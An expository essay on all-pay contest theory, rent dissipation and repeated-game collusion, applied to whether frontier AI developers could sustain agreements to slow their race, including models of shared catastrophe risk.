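# Cooperation among AI developers: when agreements to stop racing hold in all-pay contests

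## How all-pay contests turn rivalry into wasted R&amp;D

An all-pay contest is one in which every entrant pays for its effort, win or lose. Lawsuits, election campaigns, wars and patent races all work this way. A drug company that reaches the patent office second does not get its research budget back, whereas a losing bidder at an ordinary auction keeps its money.

Economists came to the subject by studying monopoly. As the textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* recounts, Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that the usual estimates of what monopolies cost society left out what firms spend to become monopolists. Would-be monopolists pay for lawsuits, bribes and lobbying (Alexander Graham Bell faced 600 lawsuits over the telephone patent), and this spending can use up most of the profit at stake. In 1974 Anne Krueger, studying domestic producers that pressed for laws against foreign competition,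 called such efforts rent-seeking, where a rent is income from holding a protected position.

Developers of advanced AI are in a similar situation. Each pays for chips, electricity and researchers, hoping to build more capable systems before its rivals. If much of that spending only keeps a company level with the others, they could all be better off agreeing to spend less or go slower. Whether they would keep such an agreement depends on what each would gain by breaking it, and working that out requires knowing what rivals spend without an agreement.

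### What rivals spend without an agreement

Every model of a contest needs a contest success function, a rule that turns everyone's spending into each entrant's chance of winning. In a Tullock contest, which uses the best-known rule, proposed by Tullock in 1980, each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If there are two firms and one spends 30 while the other spends 10, the first wins with probability three quarters. If nobody spends anything, all have the same chance.

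The analysis also has to predict where spending will settle. For this, economists use the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant can gain by changing its own choice alone. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for the contestants, and in this case it is rather bad.

Take a prize worth V. A contestant spends x, and its rivals together spend Y. Its expected payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus what it spent:

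V · x/(x + Y) − x

One more dollar of spending adds V · Y/(x + Y)² to the expected winnings. The contestant keeps spending as long as that amount exceeds the dollar it costs, and stops where the two are equal:

V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1

Now let there be n identical contestants. They all face the same sum and all choose the same x, so Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Putting these into the condition gives

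x = (n − 1)V/n²

Each of the n contestants has a 1/n chance of winning the prize V, so it wins V/n on average. After its spending, it keeps V/n² on average. Together, the contestants spend (n − 1)V/n. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* proves that this is the only equilibrium.

Rent dissipation is the share of the prize's value that the contestants together spend competing for it. In the Tullock contest with n contestants, this share is (n − 1)/n, so two rivals spend half of the prize's value and five spend four fifths.

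| Contestants | Each spends | Each keeps, on average | All together spend | Each would keep if nobody spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 80 | 20 |

*Own calculation from the formulas above, for a prize worth 100.*

Each contestant spends less when there are five than when there are two, because a smaller chance of winning is worth less effort. Total spending is still higher with five, and it approaches the full value of the prize as the number of contestants grows very large.

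A contest with few entrants can still be expensive, though. In Corchón's model, people choose between joining the contest and doing something productive, and they join until the two pay the same. Suppose the prize is 100 and the productive alternative pays 4. Then five enter and spend 80 in total, which leaves each with 4, the same amount it gave up to enter. The spending and the five forgone incomes (20) together equal the whole prize (own calculation). Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, prove more generally that when entry costs are small, rivals use up almost all of the prize once those costs are counted. So if only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier AI, the total cost of their rivalry should include the expense that keeps the others out.

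Inequality between rivals reduces the waste. When one of two rivals gets three times as much out of each dollar as the other, Cornes and Hartley's formula gives a dissipation of 37.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for equal rivals. The weaker firm has less reason to try, so the stronger firm can ease off too.

### When the highest spender always wins

Luck matters a good deal under Tullock's rule, since a firm that spends a quarter of the total still wins a quarter of the time. Raising each firm's spending to a power before calculating the shares changes how sensitive the contest is to spending. A power of zero makes the contest a pure lottery. As the power grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender always wins.

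*The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) works out all the equilibria of this game, which economists had already used as a model of R&D races. No fixed level of spending is stable. If two firms both spend 40, either would rather spend 41 and win outright. If one spends 41 and the other 40, the loser would rather have spent nothing, but then the winner could have won with almost nothing. Each firm therefore has to keep its spending unpredictable.

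With two firms and a prize of 100, in equilibrium each firm picks its spending at random, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. A firm that spends 60 then beats its rival 60 percent of the time, so it wins 60 on average, which equals what it spent. Every other amount in that range also earns zero profit on average, so neither firm has a reason to prefer one amount over another.

Each firm spends 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the entire prize. In half of all such contests, the two spend more than the prize is worth (own calculation). Adding more equally matched firms changes how much each one spends. Baye and colleagues found that with three or more there are infinitely many equilibria, and in all of them expected total spending equals the prize and each firm expects to earn zero.

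Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, showed that even for high powers in Tullock's formula, no Nash equilibrium has the rivals together spending more than the prize on average, because a firm can always stay out and lose nothing. Some early writers had thought that they would spend more.

Complete waste also requires rivals of equal strength. In the all-pay auction, total spending falls as one contestant comes to value the prize more than the other. However, *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) finds that this result depends on everyone knowing how much the others value the prize. AI companies guard such information closely, so a clear leader is weaker evidence of low waste than the simple model suggests.

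### What an agreement saves, and why each party would break it

In the earlier Tullock contest, five firms each spend 16 for a prize of 100. If they all agree to halve their budgets, each spends 8 and still has a one-in-five chance of winning, because its share of total spending is unchanged. Each firm's expected profit rises from 4 to 12. Together they save 40, and they would save 80 if they cut spending to zero.

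Corchón treats this as a general property of some contest success functions. Under these functions, multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the odds unchanged, just as switching from dollars to euros would. The logit rule, another common choice, lacks this property because its odds depend on the absolute gap in effort. If a leader spends 30 against a rival's 10 and both halve their budgets, the gap shrinks from 20 to 10 and the leader's odds get worse. The difference between the two rules doesn't matter to evenly matched firms, but it does to a firm that is ahead, which may want different terms.

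The trouble starts once the cut is in place. In the original equilibrium the last dollar each firm spent brought back exactly one dollar of expected prize. After everyone has halved, the next dollar brings back two. If everyone has cut to a tenth, it brings back ten. The deeper the cut, the better the return on cheating. One of the five firms, seeing the others at 8, would do best to spend about 24.6, which is more than it spent before there was any agreement. It would then keep about 18.9 instead of 12. The four that kept their word would be down to about 6 each, and they too would now do better by spending more. (These are own calculations from the payoff formula.)

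When firms agree to spend nothing, the temptation to cheat is extreme. Under Tullock's rule, a firm that spends one dollar against a rival's zero is certain to win, so with two firms and a prize of 100, cheating raises a firm's expected payoff from 50 to nearly 100. This is partly a quirk of the formula, since spending one dollar wouldn't win a real research race. Boudreau and Shunda (2015), in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise*, use a rule that includes some luck, which works as if every contestant started with a small amount of free effort. If that amount is 1, the best way to cheat against a rival that spends nothing is to spend 8. The cheating firm then earns 82, still well above the 50 it would earn by keeping the agreement (own calculation).

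This is a prisoner's dilemma: everyone prefers mutual restraint to mutual competition, but everyone also prefers cheating to restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies described their position similarly at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The mathematics supports that pessimism when the contest happens only once and nobody can enforce the deal. A repeated contest lets the parties punish cheating, which helps if they care enough about the future.

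### Three harms of racing

So far, the only harm is the money the contestants lose. Most people who worry about an AI race fear something worse, so it helps to distinguish three harms: duplicated spending, neglected safety, and a risk of disaster that falls on everyone.

The formulas above measure duplicated spending, which would also occur in a race to patent a better toaster. The contestants and their investors bear this cost, and it can be enormous without putting anyone in danger.

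Racing can also lead firms to neglect safety by changing what they spend money on. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. The paper finds that when the industry's total resources are fixed, having more firms shifts resources toward speed. A measure of rent dissipation would miss this harm because total spending need not change. The harm still follows the logic of a contest, however. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a collective action problem in which every company invests less in safety than it would like and they all end up in much the same relative positions.

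In Fudenberg and Koh's model, advancing the technology raises the chance of a disaster that permanently ends every firm's profits. Only the leading firm's progress determines that chance, so a firm in second place cannot protect itself from a reckless leader by being careful.

A race can raise the risk of catastrophe even if no lab puts less into safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which each lab puts a fixed share of its computing power into safety and chooses how much to put into making its AI systems more capable. A lab that goes faster reaches each dangerous level of capability with less safety knowledge because it has had less time to learn. In the model, three racing labs get through the critical period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while under a common rule on research they take 69 months and the chance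 falls to 4.1 percent.

Those figures come from an illustrative scenario, so they don't indicate the actual odds, but they are useful for comparing remedies. If a regulator leaves speed alone but makes every lab put a quarter of its computing power into safety, five times the baseline share, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 53.6 percent. Most of the danger in this model comes from going fast, and extra safety work does not remove it.

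Gan also estimates how much of the extra danger comes from the contest for the prize and how much from each lab bearing only part of the hazard it creates. The split depends on which cause one removes first, because each makes the other worse. Removing the contest first closes over 90 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent in a milder scenario where the danger at full speed is 25 percent. On these numbers, the all-pay contest is a large part of the safety problem as well as the financial one, but not all of it.

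An agreement to spend less would directly cut duplicated spending, as long as the parties keep it. Its effect on neglected safety depends on which part of the budget each firm cuts, and a firm that wants to win will be inclined to cut safety first. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous on arrival depends on the number of firms. Cutting budgets would therefore delay AGI but might, in some industries, make it more dangerous when it arrives.

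A spending agreement reduces the risk of the shared disaster only if slower development is safer, as it is in Gan's baseline. Gan also describes a case where the danger comes entirely from having a powerful model around, rather than from training a stronger one, so slower development only prolongs the exposure.

An agreement on speed could also save very little money. In Gan's model, labs use the same chips for research, safety work and serving customers, so a lab that cuts its research can sell the computing power instead. This reduces the danger without reducing the electricity bill. Companies that say they want to "slow down" may therefore mean a deal quite different from the one in which five firms each cut from 16 to 8.

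### How well the model fits AI development

The defining assumption of an all-pay contest is that effort is sunk, regardless of who wins. Konrad's *Strategy and Dynamics in Contests* puts this at the centre of the theory. The assumption is right for a training run, because a lab cannot recover the money it spent on electricity if a rival releases a better model the following week. It is less accurate for chips, because a lab that falls behind still owns a data centre and can use it to serve customers or rent it out. The unrecoverable part of an AI company's budget is therefore smaller than the headline figure, and using the headline figure in the formula would overstate the loss.

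Tullock's rule has a basis in models of research, even though research outcomes depend on ideas and luck as much as on money. Corchón's survey credits *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003), among others, with deriving rules of this family from models of innovation tournaments and patent races.

Early leads are valuable in AI, which is another reason to expect hard competition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists market share, the best talent and data, and the power to set industry standards as rewards for moving first. But a one-shot contest cannot represent a lead, because everyone chooses a budget once, at the same time. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* criticizes a family of older models for the same reason. Past research has no effect on a firm's present chances in those models, so nobody can get ahead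 and the game is not really a race. Once leads are possible, a follower that cannot jump past the leader will give up, even if its chances are almost as good. The Tullock formulas therefore probably overstate the waste in a race with a settled leader, and describe a close race better.

The model gives the loser nothing, which fits AI less well because the second-best company still sells a product. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by letting both firms earn profits continuously, with each firm's profit rising as its own technology improves and falling as its rival's does. How much this matters depends on why the loser earns money. If Tullock's rule is read as dividing a market instead of picking a winner, a firm with 30 percent of the effort gets 30 percent of the sales, and all the results above carry over unchanged. If the loser instead earns a fixed amount whatever it spends, the firms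 compete only for the gap between winning and losing. For example, if the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 40, two firms compete for 60, and each spends 15 instead of the 25 it would spend if the loser got nothing (own calculation).

*A Partially Exclusive Rent-Seeking Contest* (Leppälä, 2021) finds that allowing more than one winner increases total effort and waste, though it might seem to make a contest gentler. The paper addresses the Tullock paradox, which is that measured spending on rent-seeking tends to be far below the value of the prize, while theory predicts that it should use up most of that value. Contests with several winners can explain the low measurements even though they increase total waste.

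The assumption of a fixed prize fits AI least well. Lobbyists who fight over a monopoly do not make it more valuable, but AI research produces better AI. Corchón allows for this by letting the prize grow with total effort. Suppose each dollar of research adds 50 cents to a prize that starts at 100. The five firms then double their spending, from 16 to 32 each, and the prize grows to 180. They spend 160 in total to add 80 in value, so the net loss is 80, the same as when research created nothing (own calculation). Each firm's profit is still 4.

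That sum counts only what the prize is worth to the firms, and leaves out the benefits to patients who get a new drug sooner and to anyone else who gains without paying the developer. Corchón points out that a planner who cared about everyone would stop many contests over existing wealth, but might well subsidise a contest in research. The critics of cooperation start from the same point and dispute that the duplicated spending is waste at all.

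## The case that the threat of retaliation can hold an agreement

Most rivals compete more than once, so they can punish a firm that breaks an agreement, which is impossible in a one-off contest. The same companies compete for government contracts year after year, and AI developers compete for customers with each new generation of models. If the others respond to a breach by returning to full competition, the firm that cheated wins one round but loses the benefits of restraint in every later one.

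On this view, rivals who expect to face each other repeatedly don't need a court or a regulator to enforce their agreement. It is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of self-interest. They don't even need to write it down, and economists call an unwritten understanding of this kind tacit collusion. In its strongest form, the argument holds that a fiercer contest gives firms more reason to keep an agreement, because the more they would waste by fighting, the more they lose if the agreement collapses.

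### Patience and the threat of retaliation

A future loss deters only a firm that cares about the future. The discount factor, written δ, measures how much it cares: it is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 100 next year counts as 90 today, and the same profit a year later counts as 81. A steady profit of p per period, starting now, is worth

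p + δp + δ²p + … = p/(1 − δ)

An income of 50 a year forever is worth 500 to a firm with a discount factor of 0.9, but only 100 to a firm with a discount factor of 0.5.

A firm may have a low discount factor because it is impatient or because it doubts there will be a next round. Boudreau and Shunda point out that such doubt has the same effect as impatience. Suppose a firm wants a 10 percent annual return on its money and thinks there is a one-in-five chance each year that the contest will end for good. Its discount factor is 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73 (own calculation).

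The simplest way to threaten retaliation is a trigger strategy. Each firm spends the agreed amount as long as everyone has done so in every past round. After any breach, every firm spends what it would have spent without an agreement in all later rounds. The economist James Friedman showed in the 1970s that sufficiently patient players can use this strategy to sustain any outcome that each of them prefers to the one-shot equilibrium.

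Friedman's result belongs to a family known as the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give the general version. First find the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold each player, assuming that the player responds as well as it can. Any feasible outcome that gives everyone more than this minimum can then be an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, if the players are patient enough. (With three or more players the proof needs an extra condition, so that the game leaves room to reward those who carry out a punishment.)

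In a Tullock contest that minimum is zero. If a firm's rivals together spend 100 on a prize of 100, every dollar the firm adds brings back less than a dollar, so it does best to spend nothing. Rivals can't push its profit below zero, because it can always stay out. The folk theorem therefore allows almost any agreement among patient firms, including lopsided ones, as long as each firm makes some profit.

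The theorem's generality is also a weakness, because it shows that restraint is possible but doesn't predict whether restraint will happen or which of the many possible agreements the firms would settle on. Full competition in every round also remains an equilibrium, however patient the firms are, because no firm gains by holding back alone.

### How patient the firms must be

The critical discount factor is the lowest discount factor at which a firm earns more by keeping an agreement than by cheating. To find it for the most ambitious deal, suppose n identical firms agree to spend almost nothing in each round and each has an equal chance of winning a prize worth V. Each firm earns V/n per round on average.

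A cheat spends slightly more than the others. Under both Tullock's rule and the all-pay auction, a tiny amount set against nothing is enough to win for certain, so the cheat earns practically the whole of V once. From the next round on, everyone competes fully and each firm earns some lower amount, N. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

(V/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ V + δN/(1 − δ)

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

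δ ≥ (V − V/n)/(V − N)

The numerator is a firm's immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff of a firm that cheats successfully and the payoff of a firm that is punished.

In the Tullock contest, each firm earns V/n² under full competition, so substituting V/n² for N gives a critical discount factor of n/(n + 1). In the all-pay auction, each firm's expected profit under full competition is zero, so the critical discount factor is (n − 1)/n.

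| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Each earns per round under the agreement | 50 | 20 |
| A cheat earns in the round when it cheats | 100 | 100 |
| Each earns per round after a collapse, Tullock contest | 25 | 4 |
| Critical discount factor, Tullock contest | 2/3 (0.67) | 5/6 (0.83) |
| Each earns per round after a collapse, all-pay auction | 0 | 0 |
| Critical discount factor, all-pay auction | 1/2 (0.50) | 4/5 (0.80) |

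*Own calculation from the formulas above, for a prize worth 100 in every round.*

With two firms in a Tullock contest, a firm that cheats gains 50 now and loses 25 in every later round. With five firms, it gains 80 and loses only 16 a round. More firms make the agreement harder to keep because each has a smaller share to protect, while the prize a cheater can win stays the same.

These thresholds are not very demanding if a round lasts a year. A discount factor of 5/6 corresponds to an annual return of 20 percent, so five firms could keep the deal as long as none of them required a higher return. For two firms, the limit is 50 percent.

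A harsher punishment could not bring the threshold below (n − 1)/n, because a firm can always avoid a loss by staying out of the contest. Ordinary competition in the all-pay auction is already the harshest possible punishment, since it leaves each firm with an expected profit of zero.

### Why fiercer contests can be easier to settle

Rivals need less patience to sustain an agreement under the all-pay auction than under the other rule, even though the auction is the fiercer contest. Without an agreement, their combined spending in the auction equals the full value of the prize on average.

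The same thing happens by degrees within Tullock's own family of rules. Let there be two firms, and raise each firm's spending to a power γ before working out the shares. A firm that spends x against a rival's y expects

V · x^γ/(x^γ + y^γ) − x

One more dollar adds V · γx^(γ−1)y^γ/(x^γ + y^γ)² to its expected winnings. In equilibrium this equals the dollar it costs, and both firms spend the same, so the condition shrinks to γV/(4x) = 1. Each firm spends γV/4 and keeps (2 − γ)V/4. With that as N, the critical discount factor is

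(V/2)/(V − (2 − γ)V/4) = 2/(2 + γ)

The derivation holds for powers of at most 2. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) explains that above 2, the formula would have the two firms together spending more than the prize is worth, so each would rather stay out. The critical discount factor is 0.8 at a power of one half, where luck matters a lot. It falls to 0.67 at a power of 1 and to 0.5 at a power of 2, the same value as in the all-pay auction.

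The power γ affects only the punishment. At any γ, a firm earns V/2 by keeping the agreement and V by cheating while its rival spends nothing. With a higher γ, the firms spend more competing after a breach, so they lose more if the agreement collapses. As γ approaches zero, the firms spend almost nothing even without an agreement, so cooperating saves them little and a collapse would be a weak punishment.

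For n identical firms, the critical discount factor in all of these cases is (n − 1)/(n − 1 + d), where d is the rent dissipation under full competition (own calculation). Two firms need a discount factor of at least two thirds if competition would waste half the prize, and at least one half if it would waste all of it. Greater waste under competition therefore makes an agreement both more valuable and easier to sustain, at least when the agreement is to spend next to nothing.

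*Infinitely repeated contests* (Shaffer and Shogren, 2008) reaches the same conclusion about fierceness, but uses the critical interest rate instead of the discount factor. *The Role of Noise in Alliance Formation and Collusion in Conflicts* (Boudreau, Sanders and Shunda, 2017) converts the result to a critical discount factor, and its formula simplifies to n/(n + γ). This agrees with 2/(2 + γ) for two firms and with n/(n + 1) when γ is 1. The size of the prize doesn't affect the critical discount factor, since every payoff is a fixed fraction of the prize.

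An agreement is harder to sustain when the prize shrinks over time and easier when it grows. Shaffer and Shogren list a shrinking prize, extra players and unequal ability among the complications that break up a tacit partnership. If the prize loses a tenth of its value every round, a discount factor of 0.9 is effectively 0.81, which is too low to sustain an agreement among five firms in a Tullock contest. Firms in a market that expands by 10 percent a year can be somewhat less patient and still keep the agreement (own calculation), which is a point in favour of agreements in a young industry such as AI.

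Tullock guessed in 1988 that repeated contests might waste more than single ones. Shaffer and Shogren (2008), in *Repeated Contests*, a companion paper, argue against this using a number for how far each contestant expects its rivals to match a change in its own spending. As this number rises from zero to one, total spending falls steadily from its level in a one-shot contest to nothing. This argument is weaker than the one from trigger strategies, because the number measures how cooperative the contestants are without explaining why they would cooperate.

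### When a token effort cannot win

The surprising result that fiercer contests make an agreement easier to keep depends on a quirk in Tullock's formula, under which a contestant who spends a single dollar is certain to win if everyone else spends nothing. Under Boudreau and Shunda's rule, which gives every contestant some free effort, an agreement is easier to keep when luck matters more.

In the earlier two-firm example, a free effort of 1 limits a cheating firm's payoff to at most 82, and each firm earns 26 under the full competition that follows. The critical discount factor is then 0.57, compared with 0.67 under Tullock's rule. It falls to 0.46 with a free effort of 4 and to 0.33 with a free effort of 9 (own calculation from their formula). Luck softens the punishment here too, but it also removes much of the reward for cheating, and the second effect is larger. The cheat has to spend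 money to overcome its rival's free effort and may still lose.

The punishment is therefore the same in both approaches, but the temptation to break the agreement differs. Boudreau and colleagues take no position on which kind of luck is more realistic. For AI research, the second kind seems more realistic, because a lab that stops spending still has its staff, its existing models and some chance that one of its earlier ideas will work.

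How much this helps depends on the prize. With free effort of 1, raising the prize from 100 to 400 raises the critical discount factor from 0.57 to 0.62, and for a very large prize it returns to two thirds (own calculation). Boudreau and Shunda's result that bigger prizes make collusion harder thus arises because luck becomes small relative to the stakes. Developers who believe advanced AI is worth trillions are probably near the Tullock end.

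Boudreau and Shunda also find that adding contestants can make an agreement either harder or easier to keep. It can become easier because each newcomer brings free effort that a cheat must overcome. In their example, with a prize of 100 and free effort of 0.9, the critical discount factor rises from 0.58 for two contestants to about 0.91 for forty, then starts to fall (own calculation from their formula). The agreement therefore becomes easier to keep only after about forty contestants, which may matter for crowded lobbying contests but not for the handful of companies at the frontier of AI.

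### Equals find it easier

Inequality between rivals lowers total spending in a one-shot contest. It might seem to follow that a contest with a clear favourite needs an agreement less and would also accept one more readily. Amegashie (2005), in *Asymmetry and Collusion in Infinitely Repeated Contests*, finds that collusion is easier to sustain when the players are more equal. Evenly matched rivals may therefore end up spending less in total than unequal ones, because they can keep an agreement that unequal ones can't. (Boudreau and colleagues cite the paper for the opposite result, but Amegashie's own abstract is clear on the point.)

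In the earlier example, one firm gets three times as much out of each dollar as its rival. Under full competition, the stronger firm earns 56 of a prize of 100 and the weaker one earns 6. A no-spending agreement that split the prize equally would give the stronger firm only 50, so it would refuse no matter how patient it was.

The firms could split the prize unequally instead. The split that requires the least patience gives the stronger firm about 68 percent, but both firms still need a discount factor of at least 0.73, compared with 0.67 for equally matched firms (own calculations). This follows from the formula in terms of rent dissipation. Unequal rivals waste only 37.5 percent of the prize when they fight, so both have less to fear from a return to fighting, and the threat of retaliation is weaker.

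An unequal split is also harder to agree on. Equal firms can adopt the obvious rule that everyone stops spending and takes the same chance of winning, without discussing it. A 68 percent share requires the firms to agree on how much stronger one of them is, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own strength.

### Partial cuts and larger groups

The thresholds so far apply to an agreement to spend almost nothing, which is the hardest kind to keep in a Tullock contest. *Collusion in Large Contests* (Brookins and Jindapon, 2024) analyses agreements among n firms to spend some positive amount below the one-shot level. The critical discount factor falls steadily from n/(n + 1), for an agreement to spend nothing, to zero as the agreed amount rises towards the one-shot level.

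Firms with any discount factor above zero can therefore keep some agreement, even if impatience limits them to a small cut.

For the five firms that halve their spending from 16 to 8, the payoffs worked out earlier (12 for keeping the deal, 18.9 for the best cheat and 4 under full competition) give a critical discount factor of (18.9 − 12)/(18.9 − 4), or 0.46. Ending all spending would save twice as much but would need 0.83. Halving is easier for any number of firms:

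| Number of firms | Critical discount factor to halve spending | Critical discount factor to end spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

*Own calculation from Brookins and Jindapon's formula.*

A larger group needs more patience to make the same proportional cut, but ten firms could halve their spending with less patience than two firms would need to end theirs. In an agreement among AI developers, the size of the cut may matter as much as the number of companies that have to join.

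The trigger strategy in Brookins and Jindapon's model also requires little information. Each firm watches only total spending and returns to full competition if the total exceeds the agreed sum, so no firm has to identify the cheater. But the punishment also falls on innocent firms, which would be a bigger problem in a negotiation than it is in theory.

In an all-pay auction, an agreement to cut spending partway is harder to sustain than an agreement to spend nothing. If two firms agree to spend 10 each on a prize of 100, each earns 40 on average. A firm that spends slightly more than 10 wins outright and earns 90, but both earn nothing after the agreement collapses. The critical discount factor is therefore 50/90, or 0.56, compared with 0.50 for an agreement to spend nothing. In a Tullock contest, the critical discount factor for the same deal is only 0.31, because a small increase in spending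 raises the odds of winning only slightly (own calculation).

Fiercer contests are easier to settle when the agreement is total abstention, where a cheat wins everything under either rule. A modest cut of this sort is harder to settle in a fiercer contest, because a cheat can still take the whole prize by spending a little more than the others. If AI companies would accept only a moderate slowdown, they should hope to be in a contest where small leads don't decide much.

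### What the threat requires

The threat of retaliation cannot hold an agreement if developers know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so everyone competes fully in it. Restraint in the round before then earns no reward, so everyone competes fully in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. As Fudenberg and Maskin recount, constant defection is the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma that lasts a fixed number of rounds, however many. An uncertain ending weakens the threat much less, because it only lowers the discount factor.

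They also prove that cooperation can survive a long but finite game if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is not acting on the ordinary payoffs. A firm might then hold back for most of the game to avoid provoking a rival that might retaliate even against its own interest. This result supports agreements with a distant end date, but not one that a single decisive victory could end next month.

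**Visible spending** makes an agreement easier to sustain because firms can detect cheating sooner. In these formulas, a round is the time the other firms take to notice a breach and respond. Six firms that want a 15 percent annual return can sustain a no-spending agreement if they detect cheating within a year. If detection takes two years, at most three can (own calculation). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model of two AI firms. Restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its latest capabilities for a while, because a cheat can build a longer lead before its rival reacts.

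Results are a poor substitute for seeing the spending, because a company that releases an impressive model may have cheated or may just have had a good idea. Fudenberg and Maskin mention earlier work in which players observe only outcomes that depend partly on chance, and in which some cooperative outcomes may be impossible even if the players are extremely patient. If firms punish every impressive result, they will often retaliate when no one has cheated, but if they never punish one, a company can cheat and pass its results off as luck.

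**Patience.** The discount factor that matters is that of whoever makes the firm's decisions. A company may expect to exist for decades, but a chief executive who needs to raise money this year, or who expects to be replaced if a rival pulls ahead, may give the distant future far less weight than the company's borrowing costs would suggest. Since a breach by any one firm starts the punishment, the agreement holds only if even the least patient firm is patient enough to keep to it.

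A threat deters only if those who make it would carry it out, and Fudenberg and Maskin point out that punishing must therefore be in the punishers' own interest. Trigger strategies, which respond to cheating with a return to full competition, meet this condition because each firm does best to compete once it expects the others to. A harsher threat, such as spending enough to drive the cheat's profit to zero, hurts the punishers too, so it works only if the firms would also punish anyone who failed to join in.

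The punishment also does not have to be permanent. With a discount factor of 0.9, three rounds of full competition are enough to deter two firms in a Tullock contest from breaking a no-spending agreement, and eight are enough for five firms (own calculation). A limited punishment does less damage if the firms start one by mistake.

The harder problem is that firms have a reason to forgive a breach, since every firm would earn more by restoring the agreement at once than by going through years of costly competition. The formal test covers only whether one firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone, but real companies can talk to each other and renegotiate. If a firm expects to be able to cheat, apologise and agree a new deal, the threat of retaliation no longer deters it.

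If AI developers return to full competition, they might also bring back the danger that made them slow down. Fudenberg and Koh show that in that case, the prospect of future racing can give firms a reason to hold back now. The danger makes retaliation a worse punishment for a firm that cheats, but the firms that retaliate are exposed to it too.

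## The case that a shared danger makes restraint pay

A developer with no reason to fear retaliation might still hold back because it fears the technology. If a disaster would end every company's profits, a firm that races risks its own future income as well as its rivals'.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh work out when that motive is strong enough. Their model is about speed and leaves out wasted spending. Development has no direct cost, so slowing down saves no money. A slower firm gives up some growth in profits for a better chance of surviving to collect them.

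### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is its speed accumulated over time, so a firm that races for half a time unit gains 0.5. Safety, which could mean the state of alignment research or how prepared institutions are, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

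There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, measures how likely this is. With a constant hazard of 0.8, the chance of a disaster within one time unit is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55 percent. Pacing means developing at speed g, which keeps the firm at the threshold.

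A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns a flow of profit equal to

e^(αA − βB)

α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. If α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that advances by 0.1 alone raises its own profit by 22 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent. If both advance by 0.1, both earn about 11 percent more (own calculation).

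### When the danger outweighs the growth

Suppose the firms start level at the safety threshold, safety advances at g = 0.5, and both discount future profits at a rate r of 3 per time unit. (A higher r means a more impatient firm.) If both pace forever, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β), or 0.5. For each dollar of starting profit, that future is worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4

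If both race, their profits grow twice as fast, but any future profit may never arrive. A constant hazard lowers its value exactly as a higher discount rate would, so racing is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ)

Racing is therefore worth more than pacing when the hazard is below 0.5. In general the cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the growth in profits that both firms give up by pacing. When the hazard is below this cutoff, the firms cannot keep pacing forever, because a firm that races gets at least the racing value whatever its rival does.

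The cutoff is higher for a firm whose rival will race no matter what. If such a firm is slightly ahead and at the threshold, pacing lets it avoid the hazard, but it loses capability, relative to racing, at a rate of 1 − g. Each unit of lost capability reduces its profit growth by α, and the rival does not slow down in return to offset the loss. Slowing down while the rival races is therefore profitable only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 1 in this example.

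| Hazard | In the example | Strategies that are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

These results concern strategies that depend only on where the two firms and safety currently stand, not on what either firm did earlier, so neither firm punishes the other for past actions. In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader waits if waiting is worthwhile, and then the two pace together.

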